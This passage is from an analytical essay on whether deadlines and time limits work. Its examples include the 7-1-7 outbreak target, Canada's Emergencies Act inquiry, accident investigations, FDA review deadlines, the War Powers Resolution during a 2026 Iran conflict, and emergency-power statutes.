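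People who favour the target therefore read the misses differently. They see 7-1-7 as a measuring tool whose purpose is to find problems like the broken motorbike. Thai officials used it this way after a late report of diarrhoea in a camp. They found that aid workers had been contacting local health staff through the wrong channels, and they changed the procedure. Cases like this show that a review can find a fault, but there is little evidence on whether countries that use the target become faster overall.

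Cambodia has the most encouraging figures. It completed the early response on time in four of eight events in 2023, 23 of 27 in 2024 and all 23 in the first seven months of 2025. But more than half of the country's events lacked usable dates, and the mix of diseases may have changed. The yearly detection figures are also unreliable because they do not add up to the study's total.

South Sudan detected two of seven outbreaks on time before it adopted the target and six of nine afterwards, though with numbers this small, one or two outbreaks could change the result. Its records improved more clearly, as officials could apply the measure to only nine of 25 earlier outbreaks but to all nine later ones. In Liberia, the share of events that met the combined target went from 41 per cent to 36 and then 50 over three half-years, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Most of the events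 in the last period were mpox outbreaks, which staff handled faster than others.

In Uganda, Kakooza and colleagues concluded that reviewing the figures during an outbreak improved the response. They also found that 17 per cent of the 108 smaller tasks in the country's 2023 preparedness plan matched recommendations from those reviews. The match is some evidence that officials used what they learned, although a task in a plan may never be carried out.

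The target's promoters wrote or supported much of this research. Bochner and the senior author of the first study worked for Resolve to Save Lives. Bochner also co-wrote the Ugandan study with Mohammed Lamorde, who now directs the Alliance and also co-wrote the Liberian study. The Alliance supported all five of the recent studies, with funding from the Wellcome Trust. Its own review, *Real-time learning, real-world impact* (Buissonnière and Guillén, 2025), used interviews with people the Alliance had recommended. People who have spent years promoting a method are more likely to see improvement in an ambiguous trend. That does not make the figures wrong, and the studies openly report poor results.

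Resolve to Save Lives' *The 7-1-7 target* also cites a study in *BMJ Global Health* as the first statistical evidence that faster detection leads to fewer cases and deaths. That would be a reason to want faster detection, but it wouldn't show whether adopting the target achieves it. Thailand could provide a better test of the target's effect. One of its 13 health regions began using the method a year before the rest, and the country records hundreds of events a year, so researchers could compare how detection and response times changed in that region and in the others.

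Even if the measure works, turning it into a legal deadline with penalties could make it unreliable. Officials have to decide when an outbreak emerged, and their choice can change the measured detection time by months. In Cambodia the count for rabies starts when a patient comes to a health facility with a dog bite, and one case took 149 days to detect. Counting from the first symptoms, as the standard definition does for diseases not normally present, would usually give a much shorter time. An official who faced a fine for late detection would have good reason to choose the date of first symptoms.

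## Whether inquiries deliver their reports on time

Officials have less room to pick a convenient starting date when a deadline runs from a dated public document. Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 sets two such deadlines, both counted from the day an emergency officially ends. The cabinet must order an inquiry within 60 days, and the inquiry's report must reach both houses of Parliament within 360 days. No government used the Act for 34 years, so nobody could tell whether these deadlines were sensible.

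The first draft of the law did not provide for an inquiry. Goldenberg, in *Rouleau's Overreach*, traces the idea to the Canadian Bar Association, which suggested it while a committee was studying the bill. The government adopted it, and in May 1988 the defence minister, Perrin Beatty, promised the Senate a "comprehensive inquiry" that would report within a year, though he could not know how much material such an inquiry would have to read.

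### Canada's 360 days

In January and February 2022, protesters, many in large trucks, filled downtown Ottawa for about three weeks, and others blocked border crossings. Most were angry about Covid-19 restrictions. On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency, which let it ban some gatherings and direct banks to freeze accounts. It revoked the declaration on 23 February.

The 60-day limit for setting up the inquiry ended on a Sunday, so Canadian law allowed the cabinet to create the Public Order Emergency Commission the next day, Monday 25 April. The cabinet put Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeal judge, in charge. By then a sixth of the 360 days allowed for the report had gone. The government may just have been busy, but the Act let it decide how much of that time to use before the investigation of its own actions began.

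The cabinet wanted Rouleau's report, in English and French, by 6 February 2023, and Parliament had to have it by 20 February, according to a June 2022 notice from the Public Order Emergency Commission (2022). Only new legislation could move the second date. (By a plain count the 360th day was Saturday 18 February, so the commission was evidently working to the following Monday.) The commission decided that it had to finish its hearings by the end of October to leave time for writing, editing and translation.

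The Public Order Emergency Commission did not keep to its planned schedule. Commissioner Rouleau needed surgery, and the hearings opened in mid-October instead of September and ran into early December. In its final report, the Commission said that the late start had helped everyone prepare but had caused "significant issues" in producing the report. The plan had allowed about 14 weeks between the last hearing and delivery to the cabinet, but only about nine remained.

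Global News reported that the commission asked for more time, and the cabinet amended its order to remove the 6 February date, according to CTV News' *Emergencies Act commission report to be delivered Feb. 20* (2023). The change gave the commission up to two more weeks without amending the Act, and meant that ministers would see the report on the same day as everyone else. I consider this an open extension of a deadline that the cabinet had set for its own convenience, and a good argument for setting a flexible deadline before a fixed one.

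The report reached Parliament on Friday 17 February 2023, 359 days after the emergency ended.

### What the deadline cost

The Public Order Emergency Commission (2023) reported that it received about 85,000 documents, interviewed 139 people and heard 76 witnesses. Its report ran to 2,085 pages. The commission had 298 days, so it received an average of about 285 documents a day. The 31 days of factual hearings averaged more than nine hours each, and the longest lasted 11 hours and 20 minutes.

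The commission kept its deadline without dropping any part of its mandate, but it had little time to challenge a refusal to testify. A person can avoid an inquiry like this one by holding out until the hearings close. Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, refused to testify, and in November a judge ruled that parliamentary privilege protected him while the legislature was sitting. The factual hearings were due to end that month, so an appeal could hardly have produced a witness in time.

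Several of Rouleau's 56 recommendations deal with delays of this sort. He wanted the government to start gathering its papers on the day it declares an emergency, and he wanted somebody with the authority to settle disputes over secret documents quickly. The cabinet voluntarily gave him the information ministers had when they made their decision, which was only the fourth time in Canadian history that a government had opened such records to an inquiry. If it had refused, he would probably have had to report without them. In its *Government of Canada Response to the Public Order Emergency Commission Recommendations*, Public Safety Canada declined to promise the same access next time and left the choice to whichever government is in office.

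Rouleau also asked for a longer deadline. He proposed starting the 360 days when the cabinet creates the commission and letting the commissioner add up to six months, according to meadowlakeNOW, a local news site that carries national wire stories. Under that rule his own report would have been due on 20 April 2023, or in October with the full extension. The public would have waited longer to learn why the government had frozen people's bank accounts. But the commissioner would decide whether to use the extension, so a government that disliked the likely findings couldn't use it to delay them.

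The Canadian government agreed that an inquiry "could benefit from greater flexibility in its reporting deadline". But the official text of the Act, current to March 2026, still sets the deadline at 360 days after the emergency ends.

### Who chose the questions

A fixed deadline is harder to meet when an inquiry has more questions to answer, and in Canada the cabinet chose most of the questions. The Act requires an inquiry into the circumstances that led to the declaration and the measures taken. The cabinet's order of 25 April added five subjects for Rouleau to examine to the extent they were relevant: the protesters' aims and leadership, their funding, misinformation, the economic damage, and the conduct of the police.

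Ryan Alford, a critic of the commission writing for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2023), an Ottawa think tank, objected that the cabinet had in effect redefined the inquiry's subject. People had expected it to focus on whether there had been a national emergency as the law defines one. Goldenberg, by contrast, argues that Parliament wanted a commissioner to establish facts, that the Act doesn't even require the commissioner to be a lawyer, and that Rouleau should have left the legal question to the courts. He mostly blames the wording of the cabinet's order, which invited Rouleau to go further.

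Alford's objection is more relevant to the deadline, because each added subject left fewer days for the others. But some subjects were hard to avoid. Rouleau concluded that better policing could probably have prevented the emergency, which he could not have found without examining the police. He recommended that a future government consult the commissioner before setting the terms of an inquiry. The government replied that it should keep that decision for itself.

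Rouleau reluctantly found that the government had met the "very high threshold" for using the Act. In the full statement that CTV News published, he said that the factual basis was not overwhelming and that reasonable, informed people could disagree with him.

The judges who took up the question did disagree. In January 2024 Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that no national emergency had justified using the Act. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld that ruling on 16 January 2026, finding that the government had exceeded its legal authority and that its measures had infringed the protesters' freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable searches. On 22 October the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act in 2022*).

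Haste is a poor explanation for the disagreement. The courts were reviewing whether the cabinet's decision was lawful, which Rouleau had no power to settle, and he might well have reached the same view with another six months. Because of the deadline, he gave an answer within a year. The first court took almost two years and the appeal court almost four, and nearly five years after the protests Canadians still have no final ruling.

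Rouleau also asked the government to say publicly, within twelve months of his report, which recommendations it accepted and when it would carry them out. The Act did not require this. The twelve months ended on 17 February 2024, and the next day meadowlakeNOW's *Ottawa late to respond to Emergencies Act commission findings* (2024) reported that the government had missed the date. The government's reply mentioned a bill introduced on 26 February, so it was at least nine days late, which is a small delay. The reply was less specific than Rouleau had asked for, with many promises to consider, engage and continue discussions, and few dates. For the 22 recommendations about the Act itself, the government promised to consult people.

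### Commissions created after the event

Unlike Rouleau's inquiry, which had a law in place before the trucks arrived, the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 needed a new one. President Bush signed it on 27 November 2002, giving the commission 18 months, until 27 May 2004, and an initial budget of $3 million. Henry Kissinger, the first chairman, resigned within three weeks in a dispute over disclosing his business clients. Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who then led the commission, wrote in *Without Precedent* (2006) that they thought it had been set up to fail.

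The commission spent much of 2003 obtaining security clearances and struggling to get documents from agencies, and had to issue subpoenas to the aviation regulator and the military. In January 2004 it asked for at least two more months. The White House and the Speaker of the House initially opposed this, partly because a later report would come out closer to the presidential election. They eventually gave way, Congress moved the deadline to 26 July, and the commission published its report on 22 July.

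The 9/11 Commission received a formal extension and met the new date. Its report came too late to inform the creation of the Department of Homeland Security, the largest reorganisation of the government in decades, because Bush had signed that law two days before he signed the one creating the commission. The report was early enough to influence changes to the intelligence agencies, and Congress drew heavily on its recommendations in a major reform passed in December 2004.

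Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009 to explain the previous year's banking collapse, and required it to report on 15 December 2010. In November 2010 the commission announced that it would need until January. Its four Republican appointees published a short account of their own on the original date. The full report appeared on 27 January 2011, 43 days late, with two dissents.

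By then the main decision was six months old. President Obama had signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote American financial regulation, on 21 July 2010. Even a punctual report would have missed it by 147 days, so the 43 days hardly mattered. Congress had set the reporting date and then legislated without waiting for it, all within 14 months. (Regulators went on writing the detailed rules for years afterwards, so the findings were of some use to them.)

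Britain let its inquiry into the Iraq war take as long as it needed. When Gordon Brown, the prime minister, announced it in June 2009, he expected it to take about a year. John Chilcot, who led it, had no binding deadline and published his report in July 2016. Part of the delay came from a long argument over whether he could quote Tony Blair's notes to President Bush, the kind of argument that Rouleau's deadline cut short. Part came from giving the people he criticised a chance to respond. Both were good reasons to take more time, and Chilcot's report is probably better for them.

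### Investigators who are already employed

Air accident investigators already have an office and a budget when a crash happens, so their deadlines show what a standing body can do. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, the country leading an investigation should send out a preliminary report within 30 days and release the final report within 12 months "if possible". If that isn't possible, it should publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

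The preliminary report describes what investigators know so far and need not explain the cause, so 30 days can be enough. The final report has to explain the cause, and it is late much more often. In 2023 the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, reviewed 214 accident investigations from the previous five years. It counted 96 final reports that met the international requirements, or 45 per cent, and only 31 of them had appeared within a year of the accident. The association later found that final reports had been published for 57 per cent of accidents from 2018 to 2023. Airlines have an interest in quick reports, but the counts are simple, so bias is only a minor concern.

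A permanent staff doesn't guarantee that reports arrive on time. Some countries have only a few investigators, and a government that owns the airline or runs the airport may be in no hurry for the report.

India's investigators met the 30-day limit in a hard case, Air India flight 171. The Boeing 787 crashed just after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. The investigators published their preliminary report on 12 July. They had found that the switches controlling fuel to the two engines moved to the "cutoff" position about one second apart, moments after take-off. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't.

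The report didn't identify which pilot was which or explain how the switches came to move. Without that information, many people blamed the captain, and pilots' associations protested. I doubt it would have been kinder for the investigators to withhold the cockpit exchange until they could explain it, as one could argue they should have, because people were already guessing. Still, the episode shows that an accurate partial report can mislead. A drafter who borrows the 30-day rule should also decide which facts are fit to publish without an explanation.

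The final report on Lion Air flight 610 was on time, but it came after a second crash. The flight, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesia's investigators issued a preliminary report after 30 days and the final one on 25 October 2019, four days before the twelve months were up. But on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, after the same flight-control software had again pushed the nose down. The crucial decision was whether to let the aircraft keep flying, and regulators had to make it with what they knew in the first few weeks. The US regulator knew enough to order changes to the flight manual nine days after the first crash, but that measure was too weak. An earlier final report might have changed its mind, but no plausible deadline would have produced one by March.

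### A board that changed its subject

The United States tried to copy the aviation model for computer security. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, whose part-time members would be government officials and experts from private companies. Some proposals for an AI investigation board now use it as a precedent.

Biden's order also directed the board to start by reviewing the SolarWinds hack and to send recommendations within 90 days of being established. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a software company, and used it to get into several federal agencies.

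The department announced the board in February 2022, nine months after the order. It assigned the board to examine Log4j instead of SolarWinds. Log4j is free software in which researchers had found a dangerous flaw two months earlier. Officials said others had already studied SolarWinds closely. The board published a useful report on Log4j in July 2022 but never reviewed SolarWinds.

This was a failure to carry out the original order, and it may have done harm. The news organisation ProPublica argued in 2024 that the Russian hackers had exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product, and that a proper review might have exposed problems in the company's security before Chinese hackers broke into its email service in 2023. Nobody can know whether it would have. There was some reason for the switch, since Log4j was a current problem and the SolarWinds hack was more than a year old, but it was surprisingly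 easy to make.

The board's second report, released in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large companies. The third report took a little under eight months and was released in April 2024. It found that the Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The part-time board could not compel anyone to give evidence and depended on Microsoft's cooperation.

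In December 2024 the board began reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had got deep into American telephone networks. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting head of the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, and the review stopped after about six weeks.

A deadline would not have helped, because the board had no members left to meet it. An executive order had established the board, and its members had no fixed terms that a new administration had to respect. The Gilmore panel, which also advised on security, had reporting dates set by statute and outlasted a change of president. A statute isn't complete protection, since a government can withhold a body's funding or leave its seats empty, but a government that wants to abolish the body has to break or change the law.

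### What deadlines do to the work

Individual inquiries can't show how a deadline changes the work, since each had only one timetable. Two lines of research on American agencies offer better evidence because agencies make many similar decisions.

In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell compared about two decades of federal regulations with and without deadlines. Their data came from the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules, which records whether Congress or a court has set a date for each one. Deadlines sped agencies up only modestly. Agencies facing a deadline were also more likely to skip the usual step of publishing a draft and inviting comments. Congress may set deadlines for rules that are urgent anyway, so some of the difference may come from the rules themselves. The pattern is still plausible, because an agency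 that can't move the date can save time by consulting fewer people.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied drugs in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has had target dates for deciding on new drugs, in return for fees from the manufacturers. After the targets came in, approvals bunched up in the weeks just before them. The researchers then compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at any other time:

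| What happened to the drug later | Odds compared with drugs approved at other times | Statistical margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Given the most serious type of warning label | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer dropped at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The margins of error are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The comparison group included drugs that had taken even longer and missed the deadline, which weakens the objection that difficult drugs take longer to review and would cause more trouble whatever the timetable. Agency staff raised a more serious objection, that some of the dates and classifications were wrong and that the effect disappeared when they used their own records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the errors they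 accepted and maintained that the association survived.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which Carpenter wrote in 2012 with different co-authors and more data, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems afterwards. Records from the agency's advisory committees suggested that this was because the deadline left less time for discussion at the end of a review. I find this fairly persuasive, and it sounds a lot like Rouleau's account of trying to write 2,000 pages after hearings finished late.

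Patients waited a long time for useful drugs before 1992, and those delays did harm too, so this evidence is not a case for abolishing the deadlines. When Congress renewed the fee system in 2012, it kept the ten-month target for standard reviews of new kinds of drug but started the count after the agency's initial 60-day check of the application. Rouleau asked for nearly the same change in Canada, where the first 60 days are also spent getting started.

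## Whether time limits on emergency powers hold

While a late inquiry delays a report, a government that ignores an expiry date keeps emergency powers that the law meant it to give up, and it can then use them against anyone who complains.

The longest test of such a limit was in the Roman Republic. In a crisis, usually at the Senate's request, one of the two consuls named a dictator with authority over nearly every other official. The consul gave him a specific task, such as fighting a war or sometimes just running an election when nobody else was free to do it. He had to resign when he finished the task, or after six months at the latest. The historian Livy wrote that Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day.

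Romans appointed dictators on these terms for about three hundred years, until 202 BC, and no surviving account describes one who stayed past six months against the Senate's wishes. The accounts aren't very reliable, since Livy wrote more than four centuries after Cincinnatus and liked stories with a moral. Still, the limit seems to have held, probably because both soldiers and dictators had reasons to accept it. Six months covered a summer's fighting, and the soldiers were farmers who wanted to go home. A dictator who overstayed would also have had to face his fellow aristocrats later, without the office to protect him.

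By the time anyone abused the dictatorship, Romans had stopped appointing dictators for the traditional six-month term. From 121 BC the Senate dealt with unrest by passing a decree that urged the consuls to see that the state came to no harm. The decree created no office and had no end date. In 82 BC the general Sulla won a civil war, and a new law made him dictator with no time limit, though he resigned within three years. Julius Caesar's first dictatorship, in 49 BC, lasted eleven days, but he later received one for ten years and then, in early 44 BC, one for life. Senators murdered him within weeks, and Mark Antony passed a law abolishing the office. Sulla and Caesar both had armies and obtained laws that left out the six-month limit, so neither had to overstay it.

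### Ackerman's escalator

A time limit holds only if the legislature is willing to refuse an extension or a new law. Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes rising vote thresholds to make refusal easier. After a major terrorist attack, the president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two, while Congress met. A simple majority could then extend them for two months. The next two months would require 60 per cent of the votes, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. After about half a year, 21 of 100 senators could end the emergency powers by voting against an extension.

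Ackerman worried that politicians compete to look tough after each attack, so temporary powers pile up and nobody dares to remove them. Under his rule, the powers lapse without anyone having to remove them. He took the idea partly from South Africa's constitution, which requires 60 per cent of the National Assembly to approve every extension of a state of emergency after the first.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that legislatures will not enforce limits of this kind in a crisis. The executive has most of the information and can act quickly, while a legislator who votes no may be blamed for the next attack. Legislators therefore approve what the government asks for, and judges prefer not to interfere. The votes of autumn 2001 support this argument. The Senate passed the Patriot Act, which widened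 police and surveillance powers, by 98 to 1, and the House by 357 to 66. Even Ackerman's 80 per cent threshold would not have blocked the Act, though he expected it to matter months later, when fear had faded. Posner and Vermeule think elections and public opinion still restrain presidents, but statutes mostly don't.

### Sixty days of war

The War Powers Resolution, which the US Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, resembles a simple version of Ackerman's rule. A president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. Unless Congress authorises the action, the president must stop using the forces within 60 days of the report or its due date, whichever is earlier. The law allows up to 30 more days if the president certifies that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

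The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. President Trump notified Congress on 2 March, which started a 60-day clock ending on 1 May, and ordered a ceasefire on 7 April. On 30 April the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that a ceasefire "pauses or stops" the clock (Rimmer, *Trump is supposed to get Congress' approval*). Trump went further the next day, writing to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since 7 April. He did not claim the 30-day extension, which would have obliged him to start withdrawing.

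In July the ceasefire collapsed. Trump told Congress in a letter of 10 July that hostilities had resumed three days earlier, and his administration saw this as opening a new 60-day window, according to NDTV's *Trump Sends Congress Formal Notice That Iran Conflict Has Resumed*. The deadline now depended on what the ceasefire had done to the clock:

| Effect of the ceasefire | Deadline |
|---|---|
| None | 1 May |
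| It paused the clock at day 36, leaving 24 days | 31 July |
| It ended the first period, and July began another | 7 September |

The last of the three dates is counted from 9 July, when the second notice was due. All three passed without authorisation from Congress, and the military operation continued. In September, Trump said he called the operation a "military conflict" and avoided the word "war" because "you are supposed to get approval", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump calls it a war, then a 'military conflict'* (2026).

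### The argument over "hostilities"

The law doesn't define hostilities, and presidents of both parties have taken advantage of that. During clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration sent Congress a separate letter about each incident and often described the incident as closed, so the count toward the deadline kept restarting. President Biden's lawyers used similar reasoning for years of strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria. *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, published by Executive Functions, treats Trump's claim as an extension of past practice because his lawyers could cite these cases.

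The law also covers imminent hostilities, which is a problem for the administration. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, points out that American forces began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April and six days later fired on and seized an Iranian-flagged ship. On 4 May the United States launched an operation to protect merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, with 15,000 service members. Iranian forces reportedly attacked them more than ten times in two days. Earlier administrations that wanted to count each clash separately had at least filed a report on each, but this one had not publicly filed any for the blockade or the April shooting. The legal website Just Security also objected to Hegseth's argument that the ceasefire had paused the clock, because the administration was also claiming that the two countries had been in hostilities since 1979.

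The critics have the better reading, because a navy that stops ships by threatening to shoot them is plainly in a situation where shooting may start. A genuine peace followed by withdrawal would have met the deadline, as Executive Functions accepts.

Two earlier presidents had used other legal arguments to continue military operations past day 60. In 1999 the United States bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo for 78 days, and government lawyers argued that Congress had authorised the campaign by funding it, although the 1973 law rules out that inference. In 2011 President Obama continued operations in Libya for more than seven months. His lawyers argued that air strikes with a limited mission and little risk to American forces were not hostilities.

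The Kosovo argument came up again at a Senate hearing in July 2026. IANS's *Trump's Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026) reports that Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator, asked Hegseth whether approving $87.6 billion in extra funding would count as authorising the war. Hegseth said he would ask the Pentagon's lawyers, but added that the Constitution already gave the president enough authority, which would make the count of days irrelevant. Murkowski complained that a president could stop the count when it became inconvenient by declaring a temporary ceasefire.

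### How Congress voted

The original War Powers Resolution let Congress end an unauthorised conflict through a concurrent resolution, which passes both houses and never goes to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes of this kind. NDTV's *Why 60-day War Powers Resolution Deadline Doesn't Constrain Presidents* (2026) explains that, to be sure of binding a president, Congress must now pass a measure that the president can veto, and it needs two thirds of each house to override the veto.

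On 30 April the Senate rejected a binding resolution on Iran by 50 votes to 47. Susan Collins, a Republican who had opposed earlier ones, supported it because the 60 days were up. On 23 June the Senate adopted a concurrent resolution that the House had already passed. It was the first such measure on Iran to pass both houses, but CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) called it symbolic. Trump ignored it, according to Murray in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. The next day he berated Republican senators at a private lunch, and a separate attempt to restrict him failed, according to WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran*.

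The restarted clock also changed one senator's vote. In July the Republican Thom Tillis opposed a binding resolution, which failed by 47 to 49. IBTimes UK's *The Clock Is Ticking* quotes his view that the 60 days had begun that month and that Congress would have to act when they ran out. After they ran out, he voted on 24 September to end the operation, but the measure failed by 49 to 50. On 19 November, after the Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections, he voted no again, and another resolution failed by 48 to 51. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* reports that he dismissed it as a mere statement and preferred to use the funding process.

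The president overran every version of the deadline and Congress never stopped him, which Posner and Vermeule can cite as support. But they expected legislators to go along, and in June majorities in both houses did not. Those majorities lacked a rule that let them win. Under Ackerman's scheme, 21 senators could have ended an emergency after six months, whereas 34 senators could keep this war going by upholding a veto. No majority to authorise the war ever formed either, so a limit that actually took effect by default would have ended it.

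Someone would still have had to enforce that limit, which is harder in war than under Ackerman's plan. If a power to detain suspects lapses under his plan, every detainee has a reason to go to court, and a judge knows what to order. Anderson explains that courts have usually turned away members of Congress who sue over wars. Soldiers would have a stronger claim to be heard, but they risk their careers by suing, and the military can end the case by reassigning them.

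Anderson still thinks the limit has some effect. The administration described its naval mission as separate and defensive and argued that it had complied with the law, when it could have declared the law void. It also needs money from Congress. The war had cost $48.3 billion by 13 November, by the Pentagon's estimate, and Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026) reports that Democrats planned to use a funding deadline of 11 December to restrict the war. That deadline puts real pressure on the administration, but it comes seven months after 1 May.

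### Reviews that nobody held

The same weakness has done more damage to the National Emergencies Act of 1976. In 1973 a Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, the oldest from the bank closures of 1933. The 1976 act made each emergency expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Every six months, each house of Congress also had to "meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency.

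For more than forty years neither house of Congress voted on whether to end an emergency. When Congress skipped a required review, the emergency continued, because the National Emergencies Act set no penalty. A company argued in court that an emergency over Nicaragua had lapsed for lack of a review. An appeals court disagreed in 1987, holding that the review clause gave members a chance to force a vote but that a missed review did not end the emergency. The yearly expiry proved just as weak, since a president can prevent it by signing a notice. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and his successors kept renewing it for more than 45 years.

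Congress first used the procedure in 2019, when Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Those votes would have ended it under the 1976 text, but Congress had rewritten the clause after the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling so that a president could veto the result. Trump vetoed it, and the House fell well short of the two thirds needed to override him.

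The Act also sets a deadline for Congress, giving a committee 15 calendar days to send a resolution to the floor. In March 2025 the House majority wanted to avoid voting on an emergency that Trump had declared to justify new tariffs, so it adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for this purpose. This is probably one of the clearest examples of reinterpreting a deadline, in this case one that Congress had set for itself.

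These cases support Posner and Vermeule's view of how legislators behave, but they are poor tests of Ackerman's proposal, because he wanted emergencies to end if legislators did nothing, whereas the 1976 Act lets them continue. The one clear success came late in the Covid-19 national emergency, when President Biden signed a resolution ending it in April 2023. This was an easy case, since he had planned to end the emergency about a month later anyway.

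### The law that Britain left on the shelf

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 does what Ackerman wanted in one respect, because emergency regulations made under it expire unless Parliament approves them. Ministers can make the regulations almost at once and give them very wide scope, but they lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse 30 days after they were made. Parliament can also amend them. If ministers still need the powers after that, they have to make new regulations and win the votes again.

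The government responded to Covid-19 without using its emergency powers under the 2004 Act. It imposed England's first lockdown under a 1984 public health law and took further powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in a week. The 1984 law let ministers make urgent rules first and get Parliament's approval within 28 days, not counting long breaks in its sittings. The lockdown rules took effect on 26 March 2020, and the Commons debated them 39 days later, on 4 May. England lifted most of its restrictions on 19 July 2021, 480 days after the lockdown rules took effect. Covering that period under the 2004 Act would have taken 16 successive sets of regulations.

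Ministers justified not using the 2004 Act by describing it as a last resort, not by citing the number of votes. The Act applies only where existing law might not be effective enough or would involve serious delay, and in March 2020 there was a usable law from 1984 and time to pass another. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the Commons, told MPs that, according to legal advice, ministers had known about the problem too early for it to qualify. This reading is reasonable but awkward, because it implies that Britain's main emergency law doesn't cover an emergency that comes with a few weeks' warning. A Commons committee concluded later that year that the government could have used the Act as a stopgap while MPs examined the new bill properly.

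The British Act combines short time limits with strict conditions for using it, and either could explain why ministers avoided it. The evidence from Michigan is clearer. A 1976 state law let the governor declare an emergency for 28 days, after which the legislature had to approve any extension. Governor Gretchen Whitmer used it in March 2020. On 30 April the legislature refused to extend the emergency further, so she relied on a 1945 law that had no time limit. In October the state's supreme court struck down the 1945 law, and within three days the health department had issued similar rules under a public health statute.

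South Africa, whose constitution had helped to inspire Ackerman, never tested its 60 per cent rule in the pandemic. The government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it a month at a time without a parliamentary vote. It lasted just over two years. The choice was defensible because a state of disaster, unlike a state of emergency, doesn't allow ministers to suspend constitutional rights. A strict limit may therefore do some good even when a government avoids it, by leading ministers to use a law with weaker powers. In Michigan, though, the first alternative law available to the governor gave her broad powers with no end date, so the 28-day limit restrained her only after a court struck that law down.

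The laws that Britain did use also had time limits, and ministers mostly kept to them. The Coronavirus Act gave the Commons a vote every six months, and its temporary powers were to end after two years. MPs renewed them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March, much as Posner and Vermeule would expect. But before the first vote, rebels in the governing party won a promise that MPs would, where possible, vote on new national restrictions before they took effect. Most of the remaining temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022.

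### Where limits have held

In *The Bound Executive* (2021), Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg tested the idea of an unbound executive on a larger scale by surveying how more than a hundred countries governed during the early pandemic. They found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had checked national leaders in many of them, often during the crisis itself. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody resists in an emergency, but weaker evidence about time limits, since a court can strike down a ban on church services without ending the powers behind it.

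Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found in *Emergencies* (2022) that, in natural disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. The pattern was stronger where leaders could easily declare an emergency. They hadn't expected this, and thought the most likely reason was that some governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Countries with such constitutions may differ in other ways that raise death tolls, so the finding doesn't establish that tighter rules would save lives. But it is evidence against the common assumption that governments with more power in an emergency protect people better.

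American states provide the best examples of time limits that have consequences. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Until then a governor could renew a 90-day declaration indefinitely, and Governor Tom Wolf had kept an opioid addiction emergency in force this way since January 2018. The legislature declined to extend the opioid declaration in August 2021, and it lapsed. The limit held even though the emergency wasn't over, as overdose deaths were still close to their peak.

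Kentucky's legislature passed a 30-day limit on emergency powers in 2021 over the veto of the governor, Andy Beshear. He challenged it in court, and a judge suspended it for months. In August, while the Delta variant was filling hospitals, the state's supreme court sided with the legislature. Beshear could no longer extend the emergency alone, so he called legislators back for a special session in September. They extended it until January and scrapped the statewide mask rule for schools. Time inconsistency was still a problem, since the governor wanted to drop the limit as soon as it bound him, but the legislature opposed him and the court was willing to rule.

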